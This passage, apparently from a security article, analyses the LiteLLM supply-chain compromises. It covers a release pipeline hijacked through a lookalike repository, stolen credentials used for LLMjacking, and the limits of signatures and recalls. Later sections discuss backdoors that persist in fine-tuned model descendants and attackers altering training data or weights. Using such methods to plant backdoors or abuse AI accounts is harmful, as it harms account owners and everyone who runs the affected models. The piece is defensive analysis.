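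The resulting release, LiteLLM 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until 13:20 or 13:23, depending on the source. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the malicious Docker images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20. They carried the labels "latest" and "main-stable" as well as the version number, so people who requested the stable version received malware.

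The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, not including the Docker images. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but many of the downloads may have been automated. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

LiteLLM at first suspected a different cause. On the day of the attack, it reported that the intruder might have used a recently patched flaw to enter an internal system and then taken tokens from its logs. The company published its full analysis two days later and now describes parts of the earlier updates as inaccurate or incomplete. The first report was still useful to customers because its advice to replace their credentials applied whatever the cause.

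### What the signature proved

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, version 1.107.0. Customers who checked the signature on the Docker image would have had reason to trust the image, since it came from the right company, but they could not tell from the signature whether the company's staff had meant to publish that code.

Socket, a company that analyzes software packages, found a better clue in the Docker image's build record, which named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker had made LiteLLM's own release process take its code from the lookalike. A person reading the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen, but software that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the image.

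| Check | March (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) | October (1.107.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come through the official release process? | No, the attackers uploaded it directly | Yes |
| Did it have a valid signature? | No, LiteLLM began signing images afterwards | Yes |
| Did the build record name the right source? | The official process made no record of it | No, the name had an extra hyphen |
| Did the code match the official repository? | No, the repository had no such release | No, the official version was clean |

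The last check, comparing a package's contents with the corresponding code on GitHub, would have caught both attacks. LiteLLM used it after March to verify 20 earlier releases on PyPI. But the October attacker also controlled the real repository. If the attacker had put the malicious code there, the source name would have been correct and the package would have matched the repository. A SLSA build record would not have exposed the malicious code in that case either.

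LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and has signed releases without a stored key since November 15. This protects against key theft, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the key, because the hijacked release process signed with it. A hijacked process could also sign with the new method.

For most users, waiting to install new releases would have been more effective than either change. Both malicious releases disappeared from PyPI within two hours, so a company that installed only versions at least a day old would have avoided both. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages used in LiteLLM's own builds. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless somebody makes an exception, and it relies on others to install the new version first and notice any problems.

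### From the scanner to the model account

The two incidents together cover a path from an ordinary security tool to the accounts that companies use to run AI models.

| Stage | What the attackers gained | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security tool | Credentials from builds that ran Trivy | March |
| Package | The ability to publish LiteLLM | March, and by another route in October |
| Router | Malware on machines running LiteLLM, which tried to copy the keys in its database | October |
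| Provider keys | Keys to AI services and cloud accounts | March and October |
| Model accounts | Tests of which AI models the stolen accounts could use | October |

No single attack in the table covers the whole path, since the October attack had nothing to do with Trivy. The evidence for the router row is also weaker than for the others. Help Net Security notes that the malware's attempt to read the database proves the attackers' intent, but not that they succeeded at any particular company.

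A router is a good target because it stores keys for every AI provider an organization uses, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* points out. An intruder who can run code on the router is also in the same position as a malicious router operator. One component of the October malware checked a GitHub file for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked at it on October 21, but the attacker could have added an address later.

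About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker begin checking which of the stolen AWS credentials still worked and whether they gave access to models on Amazon Bedrock. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the account's users and access keys, which could help them reach other systems.

Wiz links this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. In May 2024, TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* described an earlier case in which attackers tested stolen credentials against ten AI services. They sent just enough requests to learn what each account could do, so the owner would have seen little unusual activity at first. The security company Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day at 2024 prices. The attackers can also use up the account's quota, which prevents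 the victim from running its own models.

Cloud credentials stolen from a router may give an intruder access to more than models. If the account also stores training data or weights, an intruder with enough access could alter them, and the company might then train or release a compromised model. The theft could therefore affect stages of the supply chain much earlier than the router.

### Stopping each kind of spread

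Each way of spreading needs different controls, and dealing with one does nothing about the others.

| What spreads | Who is exposed | What stops it | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Anyone whose accounts the credentials open | Revoking them; short-lived credentials; limited permissions; isolated builds | Copies the thief has already made of data |
| Malicious dependencies | Anyone who installs the bad version, directly or through another package | Pinned versions, hash checks, a waiting period, fewer dependencies | Credentials that the malware has already sent out |
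| Inherited model behavior | Anyone who runs the model or one made from it | Records of parentage, tests of each version, limits on what an agent can do | Descendants that nobody has identified |

Early in both LiteLLM attacks, a company knew that credentials had been exposed, tried to revoke them, and missed something. Aqua Security knew in February that someone had stolen Trivy's credentials, and LiteLLM knew in May that it had published its own.

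This is easy to do. Suppose an exposed machine held 12 credentials, and the staff have a 5% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that they overlook at least one is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

So even careful staff would fail almost half the time. Replacing credentials one at a time is also risky, because an intruder who still has a working one may be able to use it to read the replacements. It is safer to cancel all the old credentials first, even though some systems will stop working for a while. Someone should then try each old credential to confirm that it fails, which would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in minutes.

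Short-lived credentials reduce the need for this. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after a day, it would have been useless by October. Limited permissions would have helped even if the key still worked, because a token that could only propose changes to one repository could not have changed the release process.

Malicious dependencies spread only to those who install them, so pinning dependencies to exact versions helps a great deal. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March compromise because it pinned everything it installed. The most exposed users had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework or an MCP server that installed the latest version of it.

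Doing without a dependency is safer still. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the AI company Mistral's package for using its models. LiteLLM supports Mistral's models but wasn't affected, because it sends requests to Mistral's service directly instead of using the package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Sending requests directly means more work for LiteLLM's programmers, and it wouldn't be practical to replace every dependency this way.

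A backdoor in a model spreads without any stolen key or malicious program, so changing all of a company's passwords won't affect it. Unlike malware in a package, it may also weaken as others modify the model, so someone has to test each model derived from the original.

### Recalling a package and recalling a model

PyPI could stop new installations of the malicious LiteLLM releases from one place. Users could search for them by version number, and LiteLLM published scripts that searched a company's build logs for the two March versions. After the October attack, users could also return to a safe version, 1.106.2, and lose only the most recent changes.

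Even so, the recall didn't repair machines that had already installed the package. The October malware ran every time Python started, and pip, the standard tool for managing Python packages, itself runs on Python. IT-Administrator therefore passes on LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files before using pip. Copies of those files could also remain in Docker images that companies had built during those two hours. A recall also can't undo the theft of a key, so the advice in both incidents was to replace every credential the affected machine could reach.

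A downloadable model is much harder to recall. Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a base model after others have published 40 fine-tuned versions of it, each converted into five smaller formats. That makes 200 converted files. None has the same hash as the original, and many may have names that don't mention it. A hub could remove the original in minutes, but would have to find the 200 files by comparing weights or trusting their model cards. People may also have copied them to other hubs or their own computers, as happened with one of the malicious models that Hugging Face disabled in November.

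The hub then has to decide which files to remove. Some may have lost the backdoor during fine-tuning, and removing those would harm people whose models work properly. Nobody had to make this judgment for the LiteLLM package, because every copy of version 1.107.0 was compromised.

The owners of the remaining models would have no equivalent of version 1.106.2. An earlier release of the base model might have the same backdoor if its developer trained it on the same data. A company that had fine-tuned the backdoored version would need to find a clean base model, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result again. A small company might keep its existing model instead, especially if nobody has noticed the backdoor causing a problem.

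The exception is a model that customers use only as a service, which is easier to recall than a software package. Its developer can replace the weights on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version at once without installing anything. But any models that other developers trained on the old version's answers keep whatever they learned.
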